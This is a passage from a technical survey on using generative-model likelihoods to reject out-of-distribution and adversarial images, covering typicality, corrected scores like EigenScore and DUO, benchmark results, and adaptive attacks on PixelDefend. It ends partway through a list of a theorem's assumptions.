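### Whether the coordinates should matter

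The argument relies on Le Lan and Dinh's principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same result under any continuous invertible change of representation. They take this principle from classification, where a perfect classifier of photographs has an equivalent for JPEG files or encrypted files because the label describes the object in the picture. If being anomalous is also a property of the object, the file format should not affect it.

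An everyday change of representation can be large enough to matter, as the conversion to light shows, so the case against pixel density doesn't rest only on functions built from p itself, which a defender could call contrived. Le Lan and Dinh grant that designers rarely choose features that would mislead a density rule, but camera tuning, image processing and downsampling all change the representation, usually without anyone considering the effect on density.

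The attacker's budget gives a better reason to prefer pixels. It allows every pixel value to change by up to the same amount in any image, so the set of permitted alterations has the same pixel volume around every input x, except where changes would go past black or white. The average density over that set, multiplied by its volume, is the probability that an ordinary image falls within the budget of x. This probability stays the same in other coordinates as long as the set contains the same images. Le Lan and Dinh do not object to probabilities of regions, since the designer has to choose the regions deliberately. However, this probability only measures how common ordinary images are near x, and a classifier can make mistakes even where they are common.

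Measuring density by pixel volume can also give verdicts that few people would share. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, of which about one in 1,001 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are various near-blacks. (They print the share of white as 1001⁻³, but only 1/1001 gives the densities they report.) In a picture of these pixels, the 16 or so white ones stand out. But white takes up a thousandth of the volume of the near-blacks, so white and the near-blacks both have a density of about 0.001. The density rule would instead single out the one or two dark grey pixels, which hardly anyone would notice.

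The density rule implicitly assumes that strange inputs are spread evenly over pixel space. A designer can instead make an explicit assumption by choosing a background distribution to represent strange inputs and dividing p(x) by its density. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian, so their ratio stays the same. Bishop had already interpreted his rule as such a ratio with a uniform background.

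### High density but little probability

According to the typical-set hypothesis, the failures of Glow and similar models in pixel space could occur even with an exact density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) to explain why Glow gives images of house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them. Nearly all of a model's samples come from its typical set, where the log-density is close to its average, and this set may not include the points of highest density. The 2019 paper's claim was about the model's distribution, but later papers applied it to the true distribution.

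The usual illustration is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but points drawn from it have lengths close to √d, because the square of each coordinate averages 1. For d = 3,072, 99% of points have lengths between 53.6 and 57.2. The Gaussian annulus theorem, stated in full in *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021), bounds the probability that a point's length differs from √d by more than β. The bound is 3e^(−cβ²), where c is a fixed constant and β is at most √d. It doesn't depend on d for a given β, so the shell containing most of the points gets no thicker as the dimension grows.

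The density at the origin is e^(d/2) times the density on the shell, a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. Yet practically no samples land near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵.

For a single high-dimensional input, the typical set consists of the points that satisfy

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(p)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

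where H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p, and ε is a small tolerance. For the standard Gaussian, the left-hand side equals ½|‖x‖² − d|, which is zero on the shell and d/2 at the origin. Nalisnick and colleagues centre such a Gaussian on a uniformly grey image. That image has the highest density of all, but samples from the distribution never resemble it. A density rule would accept the grey image more readily than any genuine sample. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector based on diffusion models, still uses this account of why likelihood fails.

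The conflict between density and typicality also depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh describe the same Gaussian by a radius r and a set of angles. The Jacobian multiplies the density by r^(d−1), so the density is zero at the origin and, as a function of the radius, highest at r = √(d − 1). In these coordinates, a density rule does reject the origin.

Real images fit the thin-shell description only loosely. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 0.018 bits per dimension. By contrast, *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* reports that the probability of images, and the number of directions in which they can vary locally, differ greatly with their content. When *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) ranked a model's own ImageNet samples by probability, the most probable mostly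 showed single objects on plain backgrounds, and the least probable were densely textured. Accepting only inputs in a narrow band around the average log-density would therefore exclude many of the plain images that the model ordinarily generates.

It is also unclear why the typical set should define what is strange. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider sequences of independent bits that are each 1 with probability 75%. The typical set contains sequences with about 75% ones and excludes the most probable sequence, which is all ones. With 100 bits, the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.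 Small size and high probability therefore cannot justify using the typical set.

The sequence of all ones looks strange because of how many ones it has, but the number of ones is only one of many possible summaries of a sequence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point with the Gaussian in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The origin has an extremely unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is normal because that average is close to zero for nearly all samples. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has exactly the typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

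### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues blame the models instead. Like Kamkari and colleagues, they think CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. If so, a rule based on the exact density separates the two perfectly. This remains true after any change of coordinates, because points outside the support stay outside it. Le Lan and Dinh's constructions do not apply, since they require positive density everywhere.

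Le Lan and Dinh reply, correctly, that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, but the overlap can be extremely small. If two images differ by 0.1 in every pixel value and the added noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level in 256, the best possible test would confuse the noisy copies with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An exact density would still rank them correctly in practice. The typical-set hypothesis can explain the result on SVHN only if the true density of CIFAR-10 is high at images of house numbers, and adding slight noise does not make it high there.

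A model can generate good images and still be very wrong about house numbers. Zhang and colleagues show how with an example of a million ordinary items, all equally likely, and 100 foreign ones that never occur. Suppose a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability from the ordinary items to the foreign ones. Each foreign item then has a likelihood of 10⁻⁶, slightly higher than that of any ordinary item. Yet the model generates a foreign item only once in 10,000 samples, and its average negative log-likelihood on ordinary items is 13.8156 instead of the ideal 13.8155. The arithmetic is the same as in Kamkari and colleagues' example of the thread and sheet, but here the high probability of the foreign items is an error in the model.

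Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow can separate two datasets if it is also trained to lower the likelihood of the foreign one. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, and their results show that the training score is a poor measure of how well a model separates datasets. The AUROC for clothing against handwritten digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

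Estimation error is the more plausible explanation for the house-number results, although Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* finds that the estimated log-probabilities do not depend on which images the model trained on. This consistency does not rule out estimation error, because similar models can share the same errors away from the data.

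### What follows if the supports overlap

Zhang and colleagues prove that even with the exact density, no test of single inputs can beat chance against every alternative. A test reduces each input to a score, and a different distribution can have exactly the same distribution of scores as ordinary data. For example, take points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and move each one onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin the same. The new points all lie on one line, but each has the same density under the original Gaussian as before. A density rule that rejects 5% of ordinary points therefore rejects 5% of these too, and so does a typicality rule, because it also uses only the density.

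The theorem lets the alternative depend on the test. A rejector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch every point on the line but miss other alternatives. So the theorem doesn't rule out a good test for a particular threat, but a designer has to say what the rejector is meant to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the foreign distribution overlaps the support of the ordinary one, every test has some probability of error. They take this as evidence against the typical-set hypothesis, under which no test could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly. The objection is weak because the example with noise shows that the unavoidable error can be far too small to matter.

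Their third result is that a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than the exact one when supports overlap. Let q be the density of the foreign inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, implies that rejecting inputs with a low ratio p(x)/q(x) catches the most foreign inputs at any given false rejection rate. Therefore a wrong model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x), if such a density exists, ranks inputs at least as well as p itself, and usually better.

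Zhang and colleagues used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly. They generated 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 passes. On new images from the first model, the smaller one needed 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the exact density. Yet the smaller model was better at distinguishing these images from celebrity portraits, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the exact density. Its errors lowered the likelihood of both kinds of image, but lowered that of the portraits more.

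### When density is the best score, and when a better fit does harm

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also implies that thresholding the exact density is the best possible rule if foreign inputs are uniformly distributed wherever ordinary data can occur. Their density q is then constant there, so p(x)/q(x) and p(x) rank inputs identically, and no other score has a higher AUROC. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their result extends Bishop's argument for the rule, but the best possible AUROC could still be low.

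Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates, and Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates can always make it uniform. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does this at least when q is positive on a convex region. Applied to q instead of p, it makes the foreign inputs uniform and turns the density of ordinary data into p(x)/q(x). But building it requires knowledge of q, which the designer lacks.

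Järve and colleagues then tested whether density works better on a classifier's internal features than on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the features that a ResNet-18 image classifier computes just before its final layer. The table gives AUROCs for datasets labeled as near to or far from the training data in a standard benchmark. The last column shows the best result from six established methods, chosen separately for each entry.

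| Classifier trained on | Diffusion density, near / far | Single Gaussian, near / far | Best of six other methods, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.811 / 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.837 / 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the feature density had an AUROC of 0.933, while the pixel density of Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model had 0.064. Changing the representation can therefore make a density that fails almost completely into a good detector. The classifier discards information when it computes features, so this is more than a change of coordinates. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density was close to chance for near datasets, and a single Gaussian did better.

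Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators generally detect better, and suspect that their ImageNet-200 model needed more capacity or training. Not all of their results fit that conclusion. A mixture of Gaussians is more flexible than a single Gaussian, but on CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.629 for near datasets and 0.648 for far ones.

Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a rejector needs the probability that x is foreign, which depends on q(x) as well as p(x). In their simplest example, ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, foreign data follow one with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian with mean μ. All three have a standard deviation of 1. The model fits the ordinary data best at μ = 0 but detects foreign data best as μ goes to minus infinity. The table gives AUROCs calculated directly for this example, and its last column adds a second case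 with the foreign data on the other side of the ordinary data.

| Mean of the model | Foreign data centred at 2 | Foreign data centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards minus infinity | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the model away from the foreign data improves detection because the wrong mean contains information about where those data are. If the foreign data lie on the other side, the same error reduces detection to chance or worse. The example shows that good fit and good detection are different goals, but it gives no reason to prefer a poorly fitted model when the foreign distribution is unknown.

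Li and colleagues found the same conflict on real data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of ordinary images fell, while detection of images from unseen classes improved at every step. They also compared RealNVP models of different sizes trained on celebrity portraits. The models with the lowest likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 photographs poorly, but beyond some point, models with higher likelihoods had lower AUROC.

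Features can also lack the information needed for detection. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs almost coincided with those of cats, and a score based on the distance to each class's fitted Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.537. A more accurate density of the same features could hardly do much better, because training had never required the classifier to tell dogs from cats.

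### Adversarial inputs inside the support

Zhang and colleagues' assumption of disjoint supports holds by definition for off-manifold adversarial examples. These inputs lie outside the support of the data, so a rejector with the exact density would refuse all of them, in any coordinates. On-manifold adversarial examples lie inside the support by definition, so the assumption cannot justify using density to reject them, regardless of who is right about house numbers.

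The theorem about chance applies to the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues. An attack that moves an input along its sphere doesn't change its density, so attacked and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of scores and the AUROC is 0.5. But the overlap between attacked and ordinary inputs forces hardly any error, because a rejector that knew the ReLU network's tiny error set could refuse all of it while rejecting almost no ordinary inputs.

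Sensor noise also makes it hard for an exact density to detect attacks that would otherwise leave the manifold. In the example with noisy Squiggles curves, the attack lowered the log-density by 1.8 on average, while the log-density of ordinary images varied with a standard deviation of 42. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.51 for the exact density. A rejector given both the clean curve and the attacker's perturbation could measure the noise in the direction of the perturbation and reach about 0.91. The exact density does worse because the density of the noise depends only on its total length over all 3,600 pixels, and ordinary variation in that length hides the attack.

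## Corrected scores, and attackers who know the rejector

A generative model trained on images of animals and vehicles gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data. Most proposed fixes keep the model but reject inputs using a different score instead of its likelihood. Because no test of single inputs works against every alternative distribution, each new score depends on an assumption about how unusual inputs differ from ordinary ones. Benchmarks check these assumptions on fixed sets of images, but an attacker can search for inputs that violate them.

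### Refusing likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues refuses data with unusually high likelihood as well as data with unusually low likelihood. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right|,$$

where Ĥ, the average of −log p over the training set, estimates the entropy. To set the threshold, the designer draws many batches of size M from held-out ordinary data and takes a value that 99% of them stay below. The test assumes that strange data have a different average log-likelihood from ordinary data, in either direction.

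With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Larger batches help because averaging ten log-likelihoods shrinks the random variation by a factor of about three, which separates two histograms that overlap for single images.

The test did worse on other pairs of datasets. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of size two, 20% at size ten and 74% at size 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, even at size 150. With Glow trained on celebrity portraits, photographs from both CIFAR collections had almost the same log-likelihoods as portraits. The photographs' average log-likelihood was even closer to Ĥ than that of new portraits, so no threshold could reject the photographs and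 accept the portraits.

A classifier's rejector usually has to decide about one input at a time, whereas a batch test is better suited to detecting a change in a whole stream of data. One altered image in a batch of 25 moves the average by only a twenty-fifth of its deviation. The test also averages before taking the absolute value, so deviations in opposite directions cancel, and a batch that is half blank walls and half gravel could pass.

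For a single input, the test becomes a pair of thresholds, one on each side of the average. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* includes a close variant that measures distance from the median. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77. A two-sided rule ignores the direction of the deviation, which hurts detection when the outliers do have low likelihood.

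Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduce a method that compares many likelihoods instead of one. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model built from sums and products of simple distributions, and averages the likelihood at many points inside the circuit. The method improved on the typicality test for tabular data and MNIST, but it still judges batches rather than single inputs.

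### Comparing the likelihood with a second model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on genetic sequences from known classes of bacteria and used its likelihood to try to recognise sequences from classes discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a class is new.

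They therefore treat each input as two independent parts, a background x_B and a semantic part x_S, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). A second model, with the same architecture, learns from corrupted copies of the training data in which random substitutions typically replace 10% to 20% of the characters. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but largely preserves the background statistics. The score is

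$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \;\approx\; \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S),$$

where θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ the one trained on corrupted data. A low value marks an input as strange. The background cancels if both models describe it equally well, so the method assumes that strange inputs lack the patterns that corruption destroys. The designer also has to choose the corruption rate. For the test on SVHN, Ren and colleagues chose it with the help of another unfamiliar dataset, grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

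Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with the first term also in bits per dimension. A high value marks an input as strange. The assumption is that a trained model beats a general compressor by a wide margin on familiar images and by less on unfamiliar ones. To take invented figures, suppose a photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and 4.8 in the compressed file, and a house number needs 2.4 and 3.0. Likelihood favours the house number, but the scores are −1.3 and −0.6, so the correction ranks the house number as stranger.

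With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.582 to 0.736. The CIFAR-100 result partly reflects the detection of images that Glow had not trained on, because Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10's training images. The same score separated CIFAR-10's own test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.514 for CIFAR-10's test images, both close to chance.

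Both scores divide the model's density by an explicit background density, which gives the best possible test if strange inputs follow that background and both densities are exact. The house numbers in SVHN fit neither background, because they are not corrupted photographs and decompressing random bits would almost never produce a house number. The case for these scores on SVHN therefore rests on experiments.

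### Adding a threshold on intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues traced the high likelihoods to regions of high density but tiny volume, where the model's distribution varies in few directions. Their rule refuses an input if either

$$\log p(x) < \psi_L \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{LID}(x) < \psi_{\mathrm{LID}},$$

where LID(x) is the local intrinsic dimension estimated from the model and the ψ's are thresholds. The rule assumes that a strange input has either a low likelihood or an unusually low dimension. They compared it with the two earlier corrections on the same flow-based models. The table gives AUROCs, with the training data named first in each column.

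| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction improve detection on pairs of datasets where likelihood fails, but worsen it on pairs where likelihood already works. The harm is severe for models trained on SVHN, where the likelihood ratio performs far below chance. Kamkari and colleagues note that earlier comparisons often left out these easy pairs. A designer who does not know what strange inputs will look like cannot choose a correction to suit them.

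The rule with two thresholds matches or beats likelihood in every column, but the way they compute its AUROC guarantees this. For each false rejection rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most strange inputs. The options include a dimension threshold so low that it rejects nothing, which leaves only the likelihood rule. Finding the best pair requires examples of the strange data. A designer without them has to guess how to divide the tolerable false rejections between the two thresholds, and would generally catch fewer strange inputs than these figures suggest.

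### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon correct the likelihood of flows by adding noise to each image before scoring it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N\big(0,\,((1-\lambda)c)^2 I\big).$$

Here c is a constant, 0.4 in their main experiments, and λ measures how closely the image resembles the most similar training image. They compute λ from the features of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. An image unlike any training image receives more noise, which makes its pixels harder to predict and lowers its likelihood. They assume that strange inputs have unfamiliar features in this classifier.

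For a ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992. The flow contributed little to this gain, since the similarity λ alone scored 0.995, and the flow scored 0.994 when given only noise of the appropriate strength. Kim and Yoon report these comparisons themselves and do not claim to beat λ.

They also tested whether the flow helps when similarity is a poor guide. For a model trained on SVHN, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.76. Adding the flow raised this to 0.82. But the flow's uncorrected likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so correcting it with a weak λ was much worse than leaving it alone.

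Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the uncertainty of a diffusion model instead of its likelihood. They add noise of standard deviation σ_t to an image and give the result x_t to the model's denoiser D, which estimates the clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same x_t, and for an ideal denoiser their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t),$$

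where ∇D is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output. Each eigenvalue of this covariance gives the uncertainty in one direction. EigenScore adds up the largest few at several noise levels, after standardising each level on training data. It assumes that the denoiser is less certain about unfamiliar images.

Across 12 pairs drawn from four datasets, EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.869. It reached 0.884 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where no other method tested exceeded 0.618, but fell to 0.652 with the roles reversed. Shoushtari and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of noise levels and how to combine repeated measurements. When they fixed these choices across all pairs, the average was between 0.81 and 0.84.

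A simpler diffusion score adds noise to an image, removes it with the denoiser, and measures the reconstruction error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this score has much the same weakness as likelihood. For an ideal denoiser trained on ordinary data, the average error on strange images minus that on ordinary ones is

$$\Delta = (V_{\text{strange}} - V_{\text{ordinary}}) + \text{mismatch},$$

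where each V is the error that the best denoiser for that kind of image would make on it, and the mismatch is never negative. Strange images that are easy to denoise can therefore have the smaller error, just as images that are easy to predict can have the higher likelihood.

For example, suppose inputs are one-dimensional, with ordinary inputs equally often −1 or 1 and strange inputs always 0. Heavy noise makes −1 and 1 nearly indistinguishable, so the denoiser's output is close to 0 for every input. Its squared error is then about 1 on ordinary inputs and about 0 on strange ones. With very little noise, it moves each input to the nearer of −1 and 1, so its error is about 0 on ordinary inputs and about 1 on strange ones. The denoiser's uncertainty is a better guide in this example, because it is highest for inputs near 0, which are about equally likely to have come from −1 or 1.

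DUO combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small changes in the noisy image:

$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x),$$

where z_R and z_J are the two measurements, standardised on ordinary data, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The method assumes that strange inputs raise at least one of them enough to lift the weighted sum. Javid and colleagues choose every setting with ordinary images alone. To pick the layer, for example, they look for features that respond differently to rotated and flipped copies, which serve as stand-ins for strange images.

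### Current benchmark results

Javid and colleagues tested DUO against 12 other methods on the same 12 pairs that EigenScore used. The table gives the AUROCs for some of the methods. The first column shows the average over all 12 pairs, and the other column headings list the training data first.

| Score | Average | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
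| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 |
| Typicality | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 |
| Complexity correction | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.460 |

The benchmark based on the original failure, detecting house numbers with a model trained on animals and vehicles, is close to solved. Similar datasets are still difficult to tell apart, and DUO's lowest score was 0.544, for portraits with a model trained on CIFAR-100. DUO is practical to run, taking 0.28 seconds per image on one data-centre processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore.

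A rejector with a fixed threshold can miss many strange inputs even with an AUROC of 0.897. If the scores of ordinary and strange inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a rejector with that AUROC that refused 5% of ordinary inputs would catch about 56% of strange ones. With an AUROC of 0.657, it would catch about 14%.

The older scores also depend greatly on the generative model used, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that the same score will work with another. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the complexity correction scored 0.950 with Glow in Serrà and colleagues' tests, 0.835 with Kamkari and colleagues' flow, 0.794 with Kim and Yoon's ResFlow, and 0.540 with the diffusion model in the table.

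A detector can do well on some of these benchmarks without recognizing what an image shows. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* uses a deliberately crude test that fits a linear model to predict each pixel value from earlier ones, then checks whether the prediction errors are still correlated down the image, which they should not be for ordinary images. This test, based only on a multivariate Gaussian, had an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.99 for CelebA against SVHN. A detector can therefore separate such pairs by texture and smoothness alone, and an attacker may be able to leave both almost unchanged.

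### Defences that treated adversarial images as improbable

The strange images in all these benchmarks, such as house numbers, existed before the score did, and nobody chose them because a particular rejector would accept them. Several defences from 2017 and 2018 applied similar ideas to adversarial examples.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, state premise 1 openly as the basis of their method: adversarial samples do not lie on the data manifold. They estimate density from the classifier's own features instead of from pixels. If φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and the classifier assigns x to class t, the estimate is

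$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where X_t contains the training images of class t. Each training image contributes a smooth bump of width σ, and a low total means that x is far from the images of the class it supposedly belongs to. This uses more information than a filter on p(x), because it checks whether the classifier's answer fits the input.

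Feinman and colleagues recognised that the estimate would miss an adversarial example close to the wrong class's images, so they also measured how much the classifier's output varied over 50 runs with some of its units randomly switched off. A simple classifier combining the two measurements had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, and between 0.85 and 0.93 across several datasets. The ordinary images in these tests included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed merely by detecting altered pixels. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.926 corresponds to catching about two-thirds of the attacks at a 5% false rejection rate.

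Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the steps of an attack and plotted the density under the original class and under the wrong one. The density under the original class fell while the other rose, and the two crossed at about the point where the classifier changed its answer. They took this as support for their picture, in which the digit leaves one manifold and approaches another without reaching it. But the result also points to a weakness in the rejector, which checks the density under the predicted class. After the classifier changed its answer, that density was rising, even though the attack was not trying to raise it.

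*PixelDefend* (2017) and Defense-GAN repair suspicious inputs. PixelDefend replaces each image with an approximation to the image that a PixelCNN rates most probable within a small distance of it, then classifies the result. If the attacker moved a photograph by no more than that distance, the original photograph is among the candidates. But the PixelCNN may not rank the original highest, and such models tend to favour smoother images. With changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend's reported accuracy was 46%, using a classifier with no adversarial training.

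Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generative adversarial network on unaltered images. Before classifying an input, their system replaces it with a similar image that the generator can produce, as in the repair that Fawzi and colleagues analysed. The method works with any classifier and requires no knowledge of how the attacker altered the image. They found it consistently effective against the attacks they tried, and better than existing defences.

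This repair cannot remove an adversarial example that is an output of the generator, because an exact search returns it unchanged. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that adversarial examples made with generative models may therefore defeat such defences. Stutz and colleagues found many errors of this kind by searching over latent codes, though they were not attacking Defense-GAN.

### One accepted error is enough

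A detection rate describes the errors that one particular attack happened to produce. For a system with a reject option, the quantity that matters against an adaptive attacker is

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\neq y \text{ and the rejector accepts } x'\}\right].$$

This is the robust error, except that it counts only mistakes the rejector accepts and does not penalize refusing altered inputs. AUROC is an average over two fixed collections, while this expression takes a maximum over every input the attacker may submit. A score can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still leave this error close to 100%.

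Suppose a rejector rejects 95% of the errors near each photograph. An attack that produces one error per photograph succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker can find 14 errors per photograph, and the rejector's decisions on them are independent, at least one error is accepted for about half of the photographs. With 60 errors per photograph, this rises to about 95%. Real decisions are not independent, which could make the attack harder if the rejector rejects every error near some photographs. However, an attacker who knows the score can search for errors that will be accepted instead of relying on luck.

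Adaptive evaluations later broke or greatly weakened defences based on this idea. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that attacking the complete PixelDefend system reduced its accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, with the same limit of 0.031 on the change to each pixel value. The defence's developers had dismissed such attacks as too difficult and computationally demanding. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 95%.

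The same evaluation combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier and found no more robustness than the classifier had alone. This is stronger evidence against the defence than the fall to 9%, because a partial defence could still have made a better classifier more robust. *PixelDefend* itself cites an earlier paper with "Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" in its title, so the problem was already known when the defence appeared.

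The fall to 9% does not show which premise failed. The successful images may have been on the data distribution, where even a rejector using the exact density would accept them, or the PixelCNN may have given high probability to images that no camera would produce. An attacker can use either kind. If photographs resemble Squiggles, where a search on the manifold found few errors, most of an adaptive attacker's success comes from flaws in the learned density model, and a better model could remove them. If photographs resemble the two spheres, improving the density model would not help.

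Each corrected score changes which inputs a rejector accepts, and therefore which inputs an attacker has to search for. A typicality test accepts any error with an average likelihood. A complexity correction accepts any error that the model compresses better than a general compressor by the usual margin. Combining several scores makes the search harder, since an input has to pass all of them, but each additional threshold also refuses some ordinary inputs. Stricter thresholds also make it easier for an attacker to force refusals. EigenScore's and DUO's results on the 12 pairs come from fixed datasets, so they do not show how either method would perform against an attacker searching for errors it accepts.

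## Conditions under which abstention does help

Density-based rejection fails when a classifier makes errors where the data lie, or when an attacker can exploit flaws in the learned density. Abstention can still protect a classifier that makes no errors near the data. A rejector can also do much better than a density rule if it has information about the classifier, or about the test inputs as a group.

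### Correct near the data and uncertain elsewhere

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith prove that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, and it averages their predictions. With two classes, let p be the average probability of class 1. The network answers only if p is below ε or above 1 − ε, where ε might be 0.1, and otherwise abstains.

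To measure doubt, they use the mutual information between the weights ω and the label,

$$I(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(p_\omega(x))\big],$$

which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If half of the sampled networks are certain of class 0 and half are certain of class 1, the average is 50% and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every network answers 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because the networks agree that the input is ambiguous. High mutual information therefore indicates a lack of relevant data, not ambiguity.

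The theorem makes four assumptions:

- No training input has both labels.
- The network gives the correct label with probability 1 on every training input, and on every version of it under transformations that leave the label unchanged.
- The network's output changes continuously with its input.
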